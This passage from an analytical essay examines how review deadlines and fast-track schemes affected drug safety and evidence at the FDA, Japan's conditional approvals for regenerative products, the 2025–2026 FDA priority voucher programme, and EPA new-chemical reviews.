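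The 2012 paper extended the work to 337 drugs approved from 1993 to 2007. Its statistical model controlled for the disease, the drug's priority status, how many earlier drugs treated the same disease, the company's experience and the year. Drugs approved in the last two months before their deadlines had 3.27 times the odds of a new boxed warning, 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal, and more safety alerts. These estimates are imprecise, because the paper's standard errors imply a 95 percent range of roughly 1.2 to 8.7 for the warnings and 1.5 to 32 for the withdrawals. The data therefore support the direction of the effect much better than its size.

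Reviewers may use all the time they have on difficult drugs, so that these drugs collect at the deadline and cause more problems later even if nobody rushed. This can't fully explain the results, because the comparison group included drugs approved after the deadline, which presumably included the most difficult ones, as well as easy ones approved early. Carpenter and his co-authors also compared the near-deadline drugs with drugs approved after a similar length of review before 1992, when there was no deadline, and again found more problems under the deadline. This kind of matching can only account for recorded differences.

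They suspect that the damage happens in the last weeks of a review, when staff settle the label and consult outside advisers. In a sample of drugs approved between 1986 and 2006, those reviewed under a deadline were less likely to have gone before an advisory committee. Drugs approved in the final two months before the deadline were even less likely to have done so, but that difference was statistically significant in only one of two models. If this explanation is right, many of the errors were missing warnings on useful drugs, rather than approvals that the FDA should have refused.

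The paper also leaves out rejections, because the authors had no consistent data on drugs that never reached the market. So they couldn't say whether deadlines also led to hasty rejections.

In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reject the result altogether. They report several clear errors in the 2012 data and say the analysis omits obvious confounding variables. After they corrected the data and added such variables, the link between deadlines and safety problems was no longer robust or statistically significant. Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had also criticised the 2008 study.

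In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, a different team, Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), followed 222 drugs and biologics (medicines made from living cells) that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, they found 123 safety events, which Brennan (2017), in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*, breaks down into 3 withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings and 59 safety communications. Products approved near a deadline had events at 1.9 times the rate of the others, with a 95 percent range of 1.19 to 3.05. This estimate is smaller than the earlier ones but more precise. It comes mostly from warnings, since three withdrawals are too few to analyse.

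Downing and his co-authors also found that products reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the event rate of the rest. This is compatible with the deadline result because the two groups overlap. A priority drug approved on its six-month deadline takes about 180 days, so it belongs to both. Multiplying the two ratios (1.90 × 0.46) gives 0.87, so the two associations roughly cancel out for such a drug. The highest expected event rate was for drugs that had a longer review and were still approved close to their deadline. Reviewers may have rushed to finish difficult reviews, but the difficulty alone could also explain this pattern.

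### Adverse reactions and the value of earlier access

Olson (2008), in *The risk we bear*, examined the effects of shorter reviews overall, rather than of deadlines. Olson studied 310 drugs approved between 1990 and 2001 and counted the serious adverse reactions that doctors and patients reported to the FDA in each drug's first two years on sale. Using the same period for every drug meant that those approved quickly did not have more time to accumulate reports. Olson also adjusted for how many people used each drug, their age, sex and illnesses, how novel the drug was, and whether it had gone on sale abroad first.

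A review 10 months shorter was associated with 12 percent more serious reactions, 11 percent more hospital admissions and 11 percent more deaths, according to AHRQ. The 310 drugs had 96,751 reported serious reactions, including 17,797 deaths. For an average drug, a 10-month cut therefore corresponds to about 37 extra reported serious reactions, including around 6 deaths. After Olson controlled for review speed, user fees had little association with reactions, which counts against the idea that the FDA became lenient because companies were paying it.

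Reports of this kind are weak evidence about any single drug, because doctors report only a fraction of the reactions they see, and a report records only a suspicion that the drug was responsible. Bias in reporting could produce Olson's result only if it differed between drugs with fast and slow reviews. This is possible, since a drug that is reviewed quickly may also get more publicity, and therefore more reports.

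Olson also found that drugs with a shorter gap between their foreign and American launches had more reported reactions. A likely reason is that when drugs launched later in the United States, doctors abroad found some of the hazards before Americans were exposed. A country that overtakes its rivals in launching new drugs loses that warning. But drugs first launched abroad also had more reactions overall, which this explanation does not predict.

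Olson insists that the added risk be weighed against the benefits. In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) tried to do this using data on sales, review times and withdrawals. They estimated that earlier access under the fee law was worth $7 billion to $11 billion to producers and $7 billion to $20 billion to consumers, a combined gain they converted to 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the harm at about 56,000 years of life, even assuming that the law had caused every safety withdrawal since it began and that the withdrawn drugs had helped nobody.

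The margin of gain over loss is less secure than it looks. The study calculated the gain by converting company profits and consumers' gains into years of life, at a rate the published figures imply was $100,000 per year, rather than by counting patients who lived longer. Counting only consumers' gains at the same rate gives 70,000 to 200,000 years, which is still above the loss but not far above it at the lower end. The consumer estimate also depends on sales, and patients buy drugs that don't work, a problem that affected Peltzman's estimate of waste decades earlier. The study calls its figure for the harm an extreme upper bound, but the figure covers only drugs that companies withdrew and leaves out people injured by drugs that stayed on sale and got their warning late.

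Even so, the estimate of a net gain and the deadline studies can both be right. Philipson and his co-authors valued the whole law, including the reviewers it paid for. Carpenter and his co-authors compared only drugs reviewed under that law, and they accept that its net benefits may have been positive. In the corrected 2008 figures, 8 or 9 extra drugs out of 314 ran into severe problems. Most of the others probably reached patients sooner than they would have before 1992, and if even a few were important medicines, the total benefit could easily exceed the harm.

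The law's overall success doesn't justify each part of it. Congress could have kept the fees and the extra reviewers while reducing the consequences of missing a deadline on a difficult application. Carpenter and his co-authors note that in the spring of 2008 the FDA began to follow the deadlines less strictly.

Simple comparisons of drugs approved before and after 1992 are less informative than one might expect. In 2005 Ernst Berndt and colleagues found that the proportion of new drugs later withdrawn had not changed, but withdrawals are so rare that the comparison could miss a substantial change. A 2014 study in *Health Affairs*, summarised by PharmaTimes, estimated that drugs approved since 1992 had a one in three chance of a boxed warning or a safety withdrawal within 25 years. That figure is partly a projection, because no drug approved under the fee law had yet been on sale for 25 years.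 Monitoring also improved over the same decades, and better monitoring finds more problems even in equally safe drugs.

### Approval on early evidence

The 1991 idea of relying more on surrogate markers outlasted the council. In December 1992 the FDA introduced accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on such a marker while it runs further studies to confirm the benefit. This is a form of conditional approval, which permits sales on early evidence provided that confirming evidence follows. Unlike a deadline, it changes what the company must show.

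Drugs approved through faster routes have more safety problems after approval. In Downing's data, accelerated approval was associated with 2.2 times the rate of safety events. *Regulatory challenges and current policy for cardiotoxicity detection in oncology drug development* describes a study of 382 drugs approved between 1997 and 2016. Those that took any of the FDA's faster routes averaged 0.94 safety changes to their labels each year, compared with 0.68 for the rest, and changes to the most serious parts of the label were 48 percent more frequent.

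*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) has the latest figures. Of 52 new cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2011 and 2020, 36 (69 percent) had at least one later safety action, and half of those had their first within 2.2 years. Most of the actions were new warnings or precautions. Six drugs gained a boxed warning, and two left the market for safety reasons. The study has no comparison group of cancer drugs with ordinary approval, so we can't conclude from it that early approval caused the problems.

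The number of safety actions recorded depends strongly on how closely the drugs are studied. The FDA had told the makers of 13 of these 52 drugs to include safety analyses in their confirming studies. Twelve of the 13 had a later safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39. By April 2025 the FDA had moved 33 of the drugs to ordinary approval, and 26 of those had new warnings or precautions, compared with only 3 of the 11 that had left the market. This is probably because the drugs that won ordinary approval stayed on sale longer and more patients took them, not because the withdrawn drugs were safer. Researchers should therefore expect to count more safety actions where a regulator follows its drugs closely.

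For drugs approved on early evidence, safety may be a smaller worry than effectiveness, which is still uncertain at approval. *Special FDA designations for drug development*, a review of research on the FDA's faster routes to approval, reports that the trials behind these approvals are often small and not randomised, and that companies often delay the required follow-up trials or never start them.

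### Japan's expiring approvals

Japan tried to solve that problem by putting a time limit on early approvals. In 2013 it changed its drug law to create a separate category for regenerative medical products, which include living cells and gene therapies. From 2014, companies could sell these products under a conditional approval lasting up to seven years. Shinzo Abe's government had made regenerative medicine part of its economic growth strategy. The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *Guidance for Conditional and Time-Limited Approval for Regenerative Medical Products* (2024) justifies the scheme on medical grounds, saying that small numbers of patients and variable products can make a full trial so slow that people with fatal diseases would die waiting.

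The law sets three conditions. The product must be variable by nature, as living cells are. Its side effects must not be so bad that they make it worthless. Its benefit must be "predicted", a lower standard than the proof required for full approval. The guidance suggests planning trials with a 10 percent two-sided error rate, which gives an ineffective product a 5 percent chance of appearing to work, twice the usual limit. Its table of sizes for trials without a comparison group starts at three patients. Companies can also support their case with past results, for instance by comparing treated patients with the normal course of the disease. If they don't confirm the benefit in time, the approval lapses.

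HeartSheet was among the first products to use the scheme. Its maker, Terumo, grew and froze muscle cells from a patient's thigh. The hospital thawed the cells and prepared thin sheets from them, and surgeons opened the chest and laid five sheets on the failing heart. The health ministry gave HeartSheet a five-year conditional approval in September 2015. Terumo had to follow every treated patient and compare them with similar untreated patients. Contracts with hospitals took longer than expected and patients were hard to find, so in 2019 the ministry extended the term to eight years.

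According to the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *Report on the Deliberation Results* (2024), Terumo planned the comparison on the assumption that 75 percent of untreated patients and 95 percent of treated ones would go two years without dying of heart disease. To meet that assumption, HeartSheet would have to prevent four in five of the heart disease deaths expected without it. Of the first 60 patients who gave muscle for the sheets, 49 received them. Of the other 11, nine had cells that failed quality tests, one died before the operation, and one withdrew. The main analysis left out these 11, which probably biased the results in HeartSheet's favor, since a patient had to survive until surgery to count as treated.

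The result still did not show a benefit. In July 2024 the ministry's expert committee and then its Pharmaceutical Affairs Council concluded that Japan should not approve HeartSheet, and Terumo ended sales. The study was too small to detect a modest effect, so HeartSheet may have helped some people. The committee defended the original decision, saying that the prediction of benefit in 2015 "was not inappropriate". That may be right, because a reasonable prediction can turn out wrong. But for almost nine years, patients had chest surgery to receive a treatment that nobody had shown to work.

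AnGes stopped selling Collategene, its gene therapy for leg ulcers caused by blocked arteries, the same summer. Pharma Japan reported that the company withdrew it in June 2024 to make a new submission. The ministry's guidance lists four conditional approvals up to that point, so half of them had not led directly to full approval.

The expiry date succeeded in keeping the burden of proof on the company, and the regulators refused a product that had been on sale for years, which is hard to do once patients and hospitals rely on it. The interim evidence was the weak point. A comparison group chosen at random from the start would have given a clearer answer, perhaps sooner. Under the 2024 guidance, which isn't binding, companies should present a workable plan for confirming the benefit when they first apply, and should consider randomisation and blinding, among other things.

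The ministry kept using the scheme. One week after the council's vote on HeartSheet, it conditionally approved Akuugo, a suspension of modified bone-marrow cells that surgeons implant in the brain, according to the *List of Approved Regenerative Medical Products* from Japan's drug review agency, the PMDA. In May 2025 it conditionally approved Elevidys, a gene therapy for young boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy. In March 2026, on the advice of the same council, it conditionally approved two products made from reprogrammed stem cells. The Medicine Maker described them as the first of their kind cleared for clinical use.

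The evidence for both products comes from very few patients. The Machine Herald (2026), drawing on reports by France24 and the *South China Morning Post*, reports that the trial of Amchepry for Parkinson's disease enrolled seven people. After two years there were no major adverse effects, six patients showed signs of producing dopamine (the brain chemical that the disease depletes), and some moved better. The other product, ReHeart, was tested in eight people with hearts damaged by poor blood supply, the patients HeartSheet was meant for. They reported less exhaustion and had better heart function.

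The absence of serious problems in seven patients is encouraging but gives little assurance of safety. If a treatment seriously harmed 35 percent of recipients, a trial of seven would still miss the harm about one time in twenty (0.65 to the seventh power is 0.049). Measured dopamine is harder to dismiss than a patient's report of feeling better, and Parkinson's disease gets steadily worse despite existing drugs, so a patient might reasonably accept the risk. Selling the product, rather than offering it free in a larger trial, is harder to justify on medical grounds. The industrial policy case is stronger, since sales give a young company income while it collects evidence.

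### Who gained

The US fee law benefited drug companies. Olson explained in an earlier article that reviews became about 50 percent faster, so companies could start selling earlier in the life of a patent and had more months without competition. Philipson estimated this gain at $7 billion to $11 billion. The law did not favour American firms over foreign ones, because any company with a new drug to sell in the United States could benefit, although firms that already sold most of their drugs there presumably gained most.

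Development also did not get 40 percent shorter in the years that followed. According to Miller's *Failed FDA Reform*, FDA review fell from 2.8 years to 1.8 between 1987 and 1996, but the average time from first making a compound to winning approval rose from 14.1 years in the 1980s to 15.2 years in 1990–1996. Most drugs approved by 1996 had entered development long before the reforms, so these figures are too early for a fair judgment of the reforms. They do show that review was a small part of the total time, and that delays before review could more than offset a faster decision.

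By HHS's count, the launch gap that Quayle complained of has reversed. Faster review surely helped, but the size of the American market and its high prices are also strong reasons to launch there. Faster review did not stop China from overtaking the United States in first trials in people, which happen long before the FDA's deadline for reviewing a finished application starts to run.

Patients gain from an early launch only if the drug is better than what they already have, though the company can profit greatly either way. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* counted 1,355 new products between 1980 and 2022. More than half of the approvals benefited from special routes that didn't require the company to address an unmet need or show an advantage over existing treatments. The paper concludes that Congress got more drugs to market faster, but that their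 value to patients still needs study.

The benefit to Japan's industry is harder to find. Early approval of HeartSheet brought Terumo some sales in Japan, but by March 2024, more than eight years later, no other country had approved the product. *Japan's Conditional/Time-Limited Early Approval System in Regenerative Medicine* (2025) warns that the scheme can commit the national health system to costly treatments of unclear value. In that case, the public bears the burden of the industry's experiment both as patients and as contributors to health insurance.

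Officials who set medical prices in Japan have started to push back on early approvals. According to headlines listed with Pharma Japan's *Japan Panel Says No to Full Approval of HeartSheet*, the council that advises on prices called for a rethink of insurance coverage in August 2024. In November 2025 it backed halving the profit allowance for conditionally approved products, and new pricing rules followed in January 2026, starting with Elevidys. These changes make early approval less lucrative without changing the evidence needed for approval, so companies have more reason to finish their confirmatory studies. The makers of Amchepry and ReHeart have until 2033 to finish theirs.

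## The FDA's national priority vouchers, 2025 to 2026

The 1992 fee law gave every applicant the same deadlines. In June 2025 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, offered much shorter ones to companies the agency would select. The holder of a Commissioner's National Priority Voucher could expect a decision in one to two months, instead of the usual six or ten months after the FDA accepts the file. The FDA advertised the scheme as "accelerated drug review for companies supporting U.S. national interests". Vouchers can't be sold, but they let a company bring its product to market sooner. Makary put the value of a voucher at more than $100 million, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Hazards Ahead for FDA's Drug Review Process*.

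### What counted as a national priority

*FDA Commissioner Launches Pilot Program To Speed Review of Certain Drugs* (Florence and Turow, 2025) lists the program's four priorities at launch: health crises, innovative cures, unmet public health needs, and more domestic drug manufacturing "as a national security issue". The FDA's current list adds affordability, and its manufacturing priority now covers supply chains and dependence on foreign countries.

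Where a company makes a drug and what it charges have no bearing on whether the drug works. The other three priorities concern how much good a working drug would do, but the Center for Science in the Public Interest (2026), a consumer group that opposes the scheme, pointed out that the FDA already had faster routes for each of them. The group also quoted the FDA's past statement that it "has no statutory authority to investigate or control the prices" of drugs on sale. Auchincloss (2025), a Democratic congressman, raised the same objection in a letter to Makary.

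One defence of the vouchers is that they affect only speed, and any agency has to decide which applications to review first. On this view, national benefits would move a company up the queue without raising the approval rule's limit on risk. This defence works only if the faster review is as careful as the slower one.

The consumer group searched the FDA's press releases and podcasts for the reason behind each of the 22 vouchers and found none for 13 of them. For seven of the other nine, the stated reason involved price or domestic manufacturing. The FDA cited only medical need for the remaining two, which went to a pancreatic cancer drug and a treatment for nicotine vaping addiction.

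The FDA cited domestic manufacturing as a reason for giving vouchers to four products: an antibiotic, the anaesthetic ketamine, and obesity drugs from Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk. In these four cases, the FDA itself publicly linked a changed procedure to an argument about national advantage. That argument is more about reliance on foreign factories than about a rival's lead. Vouchers given on this basis reward a company for where it manufactures, so a foreign firm can benefit, as the Danish company Novo Nordisk did.

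Critics suspected that some vouchers were political favours. Ten of the 22 went to companies that had made pricing deals with the White House. That overlap alone is weak evidence, because large companies make such deals and also have the most drugs to submit. The timing is stronger evidence. In an Associated Press investigation, *FDA's new expedited drug program raises legal questions and concerns*, Perrone (2026) reported that FDA staff had to rush to vet vouchers for Lilly and Novo Nordisk before President Trump's news conference on their price cuts. In April 2026 Trump ordered the FDA to give vouchers to suitable psychedelic drugs, and it issued three within six days. All three drugs already had the FDA's "breakthrough therapy" status, so there was also a medical case for speeding up their review.

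### Who decided

The FDA set out its procedure in a staff manual, *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Review Council* (2026), and in slides for a February 2026 meeting, *The Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* (2026). Perrone interviewed seven current or recently departed staff members, who spoke anonymously. Their account differs from the official one at every stage.

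| Stage | The FDA's written procedure | What staff told the Associated Press |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing products | Companies apply or staff nominate. The deputy chief medical officer decides, with advice from review divisions. | Reviewers suggested some early choices, but senior officials increasingly approached companies themselves. |
| Checking that the file is complete | 14 to 21 days | Lilly pressed for one week instead of the usual 60 days, and the agency agreed to two. |
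| Recommending a decision | The review team reaches its own view. A council then votes on non-binding advice. | Senior officials vote on approval, and staff reviewers have no vote. |
| Signing the approval | Ideally the head of the relevant office or division signs, though managers may overrule. | Two senior officials declined to sign, and the deputy chief medical officer took on the job. |

Under the manual, the review team presents its preliminary recommendation to the council one to two weeks before the target date. Council members receive the background material only a few days before the presentation. They vote on whether the balance of benefit and risk is favourable, uncertain, unfavourable or impossible to determine, and a simple majority decides the council's advice. The commissioner chairs the meeting but doesn't vote on approval. The director of the drug or biologics centre then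 weighs the team's view against the council's and explains the resulting recommendation in writing. The FDA maintained throughout that its centres kept the final decision and that its legal standards had not changed.

The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. The review division can send its director or another expert to vote on the council, but most of the standing members are senior officials, and the reviewers who have worked through the data generally have no vote of their own. The vote is formally only advice, but a reviewer who has just watched the agency's leaders vote "favorable" a week before the target date may find it hard to keep objecting.

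Makary approved the first version of the manual on 5 December 2025, after the FDA had awarded 15 vouchers. The version described here took effect the day before the Associated Press published its findings, so staff may have accurately described how things worked before the agency settled its procedure. The signatures on the approval letters and the minutes of the council's meetings would show who decided each case. Under the manual, the FDA publishes the council's materials with its other review documents if it approves a product. The manual makes no such provision for refusals, though the materials on those would be at least as useful to anyone checking whether the council had overruled a team.

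The most serious allegation concerns Lilly's obesity pill and comes from a single anonymous source. The source, who was involved in the case, told Perrone that important chemistry data appeared to be missing, and that when reviewers objected, a senior official said they could overlook the regulations if the science was sound. The health department wouldn't discuss the case but said reviewers could adjust timelines as needed.

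Lilly's original two-month timeline had alarmed the FDA reviewers because it left out the usual 60 days for checking the file. By February, the two weeks that the agency and Lilly settled on was within the FDA's normal range for voucher products. The agency had also started to ask for material earlier. According to the FDA's *FAQs*, companies must submit manufacturing data and a draft label at least 60 days before the full application. This is a sensible way to save time, because reviewers can start work before the official review period begins. But the FDA only recommends early submission of the trial data, so reviewers might still see the main evidence of benefit and harm for the first time in the last few weeks.

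### When reviewers slowed down

Reviewers delayed some drugs over concerns about safety and evidence. In January 2026 Reuters reported, from internal documents, that they had delayed Sanofi's diabetes drug Tzield by more than a month after reports of side effects, including a death that the agency considered related to treatment. They also delayed bitopertin, Disc Medicine's drug for a rare blood disorder that makes sunlight painful. They doubted whether pain-free time in the sun was a statistically solid measure of benefit, and other staff were checking whether people might abuse the drug. The FDA's decisions on Lilly's pill and a lung cancer drug were also delayed. Holly Fernandez Lynch, a health policy professor and a critic of the scheme, called the willingness to wait "a very good sign".

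By late May the consumer group listed bitopertin as not approved. Sanofi had asked to withdraw Tzield from the programme because Tracy Beth Høeg, a political appointee who had been acting head of the drug centre, was involved. A company would be unlikely to leave a programme that was making approval easier, so in this case a senior official may have been working against the drug. Political involvement can cause false rejections as well as false approvals.

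The scheme also took up reviewers' time when the agency was short of staff. The FDA lost 3,500 jobs in early 2025, according to DeGette's *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery* (2026). By January 2026 the drug centre had lost nearly 20 percent of its staff and was on its fifth director in a year, according to the Associated Press' *Takeaways from the AP's report on turmoil* (2026). News reports cited by the consumer group said the dermatology division had to work exclusively on bitopertin before it asked for more time. Auchincloss listed several other products whose deadlines the FDA missed in 2025, but he blamed those delays on the staff cuts. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported that the agency still had more than a thousand vacancies that November.

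### How many products, and how much faster

The FDA first said it would choose up to five companies in the program's first year, according to RAPS's *Questions remain as FDA opens submissions for new priority voucher program*. It then awarded 22 vouchers between October 2025 and May 2026. By November 2026, 12 of the products with vouchers had won approval, some at least eight months sooner than usual, according to a Reuters report cited in McGovern's *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (2026).

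Subtracting the 12 approvals from 22 leaves ten products, but Reuters counted nine still in the scheme. The tenth is probably bitopertin, which the FDA had already decided not to approve. The number of approvals is also slightly uncertain, because the FDA's page lists only 11 up to 19 October. Four of those came after Makary left in May, whereas Reuters counted five since May, so the approval missing from the FDA's list seems to have come after he left.

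The promised one to two months cover only part of the process. The total is 104 to 141 days after adding the 60 days for early submissions and the two to three weeks for checking the file. That is still much faster than a priority review, which takes about eight months from submission, or a standard review, which takes about twelve. By this estimate, only a product that would otherwise have had a standard review could save eight months, so the largest savings went to products that the FDA wouldn't normally have hurried.

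For other products, the vouchers saved less time than the headline suggests. Many went to new uses of existing drugs, and Ryan Conrad, a former FDA official, said in Axios' *FDA chief's bid to speed drug reviews hits turbulence* (2026) that some of those reviews would probably not have taken ten months anyway. The FDA approved Bizengri, for a rare cancer of the bile ducts, three days after announcing its voucher, so the voucher can hardly have made much difference. It approved the pancreatic cancer drug daraxonrasib on a schedule typical of breakthrough cancer drugs.

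McGovern counts Merck's cholesterol pill Lipfendra among the products that came out eight months or more early. Reuters found that the council of senior officials never vetted it. If both are right, the FDA could get most of the speed through early submissions and frequent contact with the company, without a vote by political appointees. Richard Pazdur, who ran the drug centre for a few weeks in late 2025, had similarly argued in Bloomberg Law's *Former FDA Drug Chief Warns About Focus on Speed in Voucher Plan* that the agency should work out which parts of a review it could expedite, rather than start from a promise of two or three months.

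Augmentin XR, an antibiotic and the first product approved under the program, was probably a good use of a voucher. It combines two drugs that doctors have prescribed for decades, so there was little left to learn about whether it works. The FDA approved it 54 days after announcing the award and said the approval would strengthen domestic manufacturing.

### Whether the approved products are safe

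The safety concerns about Tzield and bitopertin came up during review, when a regulator should find them. Neither those concerns nor the speed of the reviews is evidence that the approved products are dangerous.

It is also too early for a clean record to be reassuring. The first approval came in December 2025, and new warnings often take more than two years to appear, as they did for the cancer drugs in Mooghali's study. Twelve products is a small sample. If each had a 15 percent chance of severe problems, the rate for near-deadline drugs in the corrected 2008 figures, only about two would be expected to have them, and there would be about a one in seven chance that none did (0.85^12 ≈ 0.14).

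The consumer group cites the higher rate of label changes among drugs approved through the FDA's older fast routes. But the FDA often accepts earlier evidence under those routes, and the drugs treat more serious diseases, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of a shorter review. A fairer test would compare the voucher products with similar drugs over several years and separate new drugs from new uses of drugs whose side effects doctors already know.

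### Makary's departure and the policies he announced in journals

Makary left in May 2026, apparently for reasons other than the vouchers. Axios' *Marty Makary out as FDA chief* (2026) described criticism of him within the administration for not accommodating some of the president's priorities, investors' complaints about unpredictable rejections, and anger among anti-abortion groups over the abortion pill. According to Medical Economics, a dispute over flavoured e-cigarettes, which Makary had resisted approving, finally led to his departure. Kyle Diamantas became acting commissioner.

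The new leadership soon had to say which of Makary's announcements were still in effect. Makary and Vinay Prasad, then head of the biologics centre, had announced several policies in medical journals. An agency normally issues a draft of such a policy and invites comments, so that companies and its own reviewers know what standard applies. DeGette, the senior Democrat on the House health subcommittee, complained that FDA regulations forbid the agency to announce policy in articles and podcasts.

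In July Diamantas replied that two of the articles had not been FDA policy. According to Al-Faruque (2026), in *Diamantas backtracks on Makary's policies issued in journal articles*, one described a new route to approval for treatments of very rare diseases, on which the FDA had since published draft guidance. The other said that the agency would generally require randomised trials for CAR-T therapies, which use a patient's re-engineered immune cells to fight cancer. That would have been a stricter standard, so Makary's informal policymaking had not always favoured looser review, and disowning the article removed a demand on companies. Diamantas also said that the question-and-answer page announcing the vouchers was not policy, and that the FDA was considering whether to issue proper guidance.

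Prasad and Makary had also announced the one-trial default in a journal, the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but it was not among the policies that Al-Faruque reported Diamantas had disowned. Their article predicted a surge in drug development without citing evidence, as Public Citizen noted. Unlike the CAR-T standard, the one-trial policy also appeared in draft guidance, and the health department was still promoting it in June, after Makary had left. A company planning a trial that summer therefore had good reason to think one would usually be enough, but it had no final rule to rely on. It also couldn't read Diamantas's letter because, as BioCentury's *FDA uses informal channel to disavow Makary's informal policy pronouncements* (2026) pointed out, the FDA hadn't released it.

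### How the scheme stalled

The FDA held a public hearing on the vouchers on 4 June. Industry speakers suggested improvements and several observers criticised the scheme, according to RAPS's *Stakeholders offer suggestions for improving FDA's CNPV program*. The agency awarded no more vouchers after Makary left.

On 12 November Reuters, drawing on six sources and internal documents, reported that the FDA had shelved the scheme (pharmaphorum, *Are Makary's priority review vouchers about to be canned?*, 2026). The council had gone dormant, and career scientists were again setting the timelines for the nine remaining products. One source said FDA leaders had told companies that they could still apply but that their applications would not advance (Kuntz, *FDA Shelves Fast-Track Drug Review Initiative*, 2026). A health department spokesperson denied that the scheme was over, saying that the pilot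 was "ongoing" and that the FDA was using feedback from the hearing to refine it.

These statements conflict less than they seem to, because an agency can keep a scheme open without awarding anything. So far the evidence fits Reuters' account better, but a new voucher or published guidance would support the department's.

The scheme was easy to end because no law had established it. Dan Troy, the FDA's top lawyer under George W. Bush, thought the commissioner had broad authority to reorganise reviews, but warned Perrone that the next administration could wipe out anything created by press release. Congress must renew the user-fee law by the end of September 2027, and could use the renewal to revive the vouchers or ban them.

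### Which checks worked

Reviewers' freedom to ask for more time was the most direct protection, and it delayed decisions on several products. Personal legal risk also had some effect. George Tidmarsh, the head of the drug centre, declined to sign approvals under the scheme because he doubted its legality. Sara Brenner, the FDA's principal deputy commissioner, also declined after looking into the legal position. Some large drugmakers hesitated to take part for similar reasons, according to Reuters' *Some drugmakers quietly concerned about legal risk with speedy FDA review program* (2026). But the officials' refusals didn't stop the approvals, because the agency found someone else to sign.

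Most of what outsiders know about how the scheme worked comes from leaks. Nearly all of the FDA's senior career officials left in the first year of the administration, and Medical Economics links the steady leaks to those departures. Congressional letters produced less information while Makary was in charge. Auchincloss wrote in September 2025 and had no reply by mid-November. DeGette wrote early in 2026 and got an answer only in July, from Makary's successor. Both were in the minority party and couldn't compel the agency to respond.

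The change of leadership did the most to halt the scheme, but it happened for other reasons. The council might still be voting if Makary had disagreed less with the White House over e-cigarettes.

The program lacked several ordinary protections. The FDA had not published detailed selection criteria when it began choosing products, and it kept its written reasons for each choice internal. The manual did not set up a dissent channel, a formal way for reviewers to record disagreement and get an answer, although the agency's existing procedures for settling disagreements still applied.

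The scheme also gave too many jobs to the same people. Council members advised on which products deserved a voucher and later voted on whether those products should be approved, although the manual states that selection for a voucher does not influence the scientific review. The deputy chief medical officer made the final choice of products, had a vote on the council and, according to Perrone's sources, took on signing the approvals. Reviewers who needed more time had to ask the same official for permission.

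## Case records from chemical registration in the United States and the European Union

FDA reviewers could ask for more time on a voucher product, and some got it. EPA scientists have 90 days to review a new industrial chemical, a deadline the agency usually misses.

### How the EPA reviews a new chemical

A company that wants to make or import a new chemical sends the EPA a premanufacture notice under section 5 of the Toxic Substances Control Act. The 90-day review period starts once staff have checked that the notice is complete. GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, describes a 13-step process. Chemists examine the substance, and other specialists estimate how it will move, change or build up in the environment. Engineers, often using predictive models, estimate how much will escape and how much workers will be exposed to. Toxicologists assess the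 hazard to wildlife and people. Staff then combine the hazard and exposure findings to estimate the risk.

The human hazard assessment causes the most argument. Toxicologists often have "little-to-no test data" on the new chemical, according to the *Report of Investigation* (2024) by the EPA's Office of Inspector General, the agency's independent watchdog. They instead use animal studies of an analogue, an existing chemical with a similar structure. The "point of departure" they take from those studies is usually the lowest dose that caused visible harm.

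Toxicologists compare that dose with the expected exposure. Suppose the agency wants the dose to be at least 100 times the exposure. If the analogue harmed animals at 100 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day and workers would take in 0.5, the ratio is 200 and the chemical passes. If the toxicologist picks a different analogue that caused harm at 10 milligrams, the ratio is only 20 and the same chemical fails.

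The agency must then make one of five findings. Every finding except "not likely to present an unreasonable risk" usually leads to an order, which may require testing or protective equipment, or limit releases to air and water.

Congress created this duty in 2016. Before then, a company could start production when the review period ended unless the EPA stepped in. *The EPA Lacks Complete Guidance for the New Chemicals Program* (2023), an audit by the EPA Office of Inspector General, reports that staff fully reviewed about 20 percent of notices and dropped the rest from review. The 2016 amendments required the EPA to make a finding on every chemical, covering foreseeable uses as well as intended ones. The same number of notices now needed about five times as many full assessments, but the division that did them got no more staff or contractors. The EPA could charge companies fees, but it collected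 $2.7 million in fiscal 2019 and $5.5 million in 2020, well below its projections. From 2017 through 2022, it finished fewer than one review in ten within the initial 90 days.

### Why this review is easy to press

An assessor who relies on an analogue has no test result on the new chemical itself that could settle a dispute. The division had no written guidance on choosing the best analogue during the years the scientists complained about. A manager or a company could nearly always propose a different analogue, and sometimes they would be right to do so.

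The backlog gave managers a reason to push assessors to work faster. One manager called the 90-day deadline "ridiculous" and said everyone knew that staff couldn't meet it. When nearly every file is late, a supervisor can criticise almost any assessor for lateness. Managers described the pressure from agency leaders to clear the backlog as "intense", and most of it fell on the human health assessors, whose part took longest. A political appointee complained that particular assessors were "slow".

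Companies could add to the delay. After the EPA tells a company its tentative conclusion, the company may dispute it or send more information, which staff must consider whenever it arrives. The average case went through two or three of these rounds. One official testified that staff finished sooner when they identified fewer hazards. Holmström and Milgrom's theory predicts problems in such a job, because managers can count finished files but not the hazards an assessor decided not to argue about.

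### What the scientists alleged

In June 2021 Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), a group that represents government whistleblowers, complained to the inspector general on behalf of four EPA scientists. It was the first of six complaints, according to PEER's published account.

According to MedPage Today's *EPA Scientists Say They Were Pressured to Downplay Health Harms From Chemicals*, the scientists said managers had encouraged them to delete evidence of harms such as cancer, miscarriage and neurological problems, and had sometimes deleted it themselves. They also said supervisors had marked them down for disagreeing. One told investigators that in March 2020 the office's senior science adviser had shouted that a company was angry and that the assessor would have to "delete these hazards". The scientists said pressure from industry continued after the Trump administration,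 under President Biden.

### What the inspector general found on the assessments

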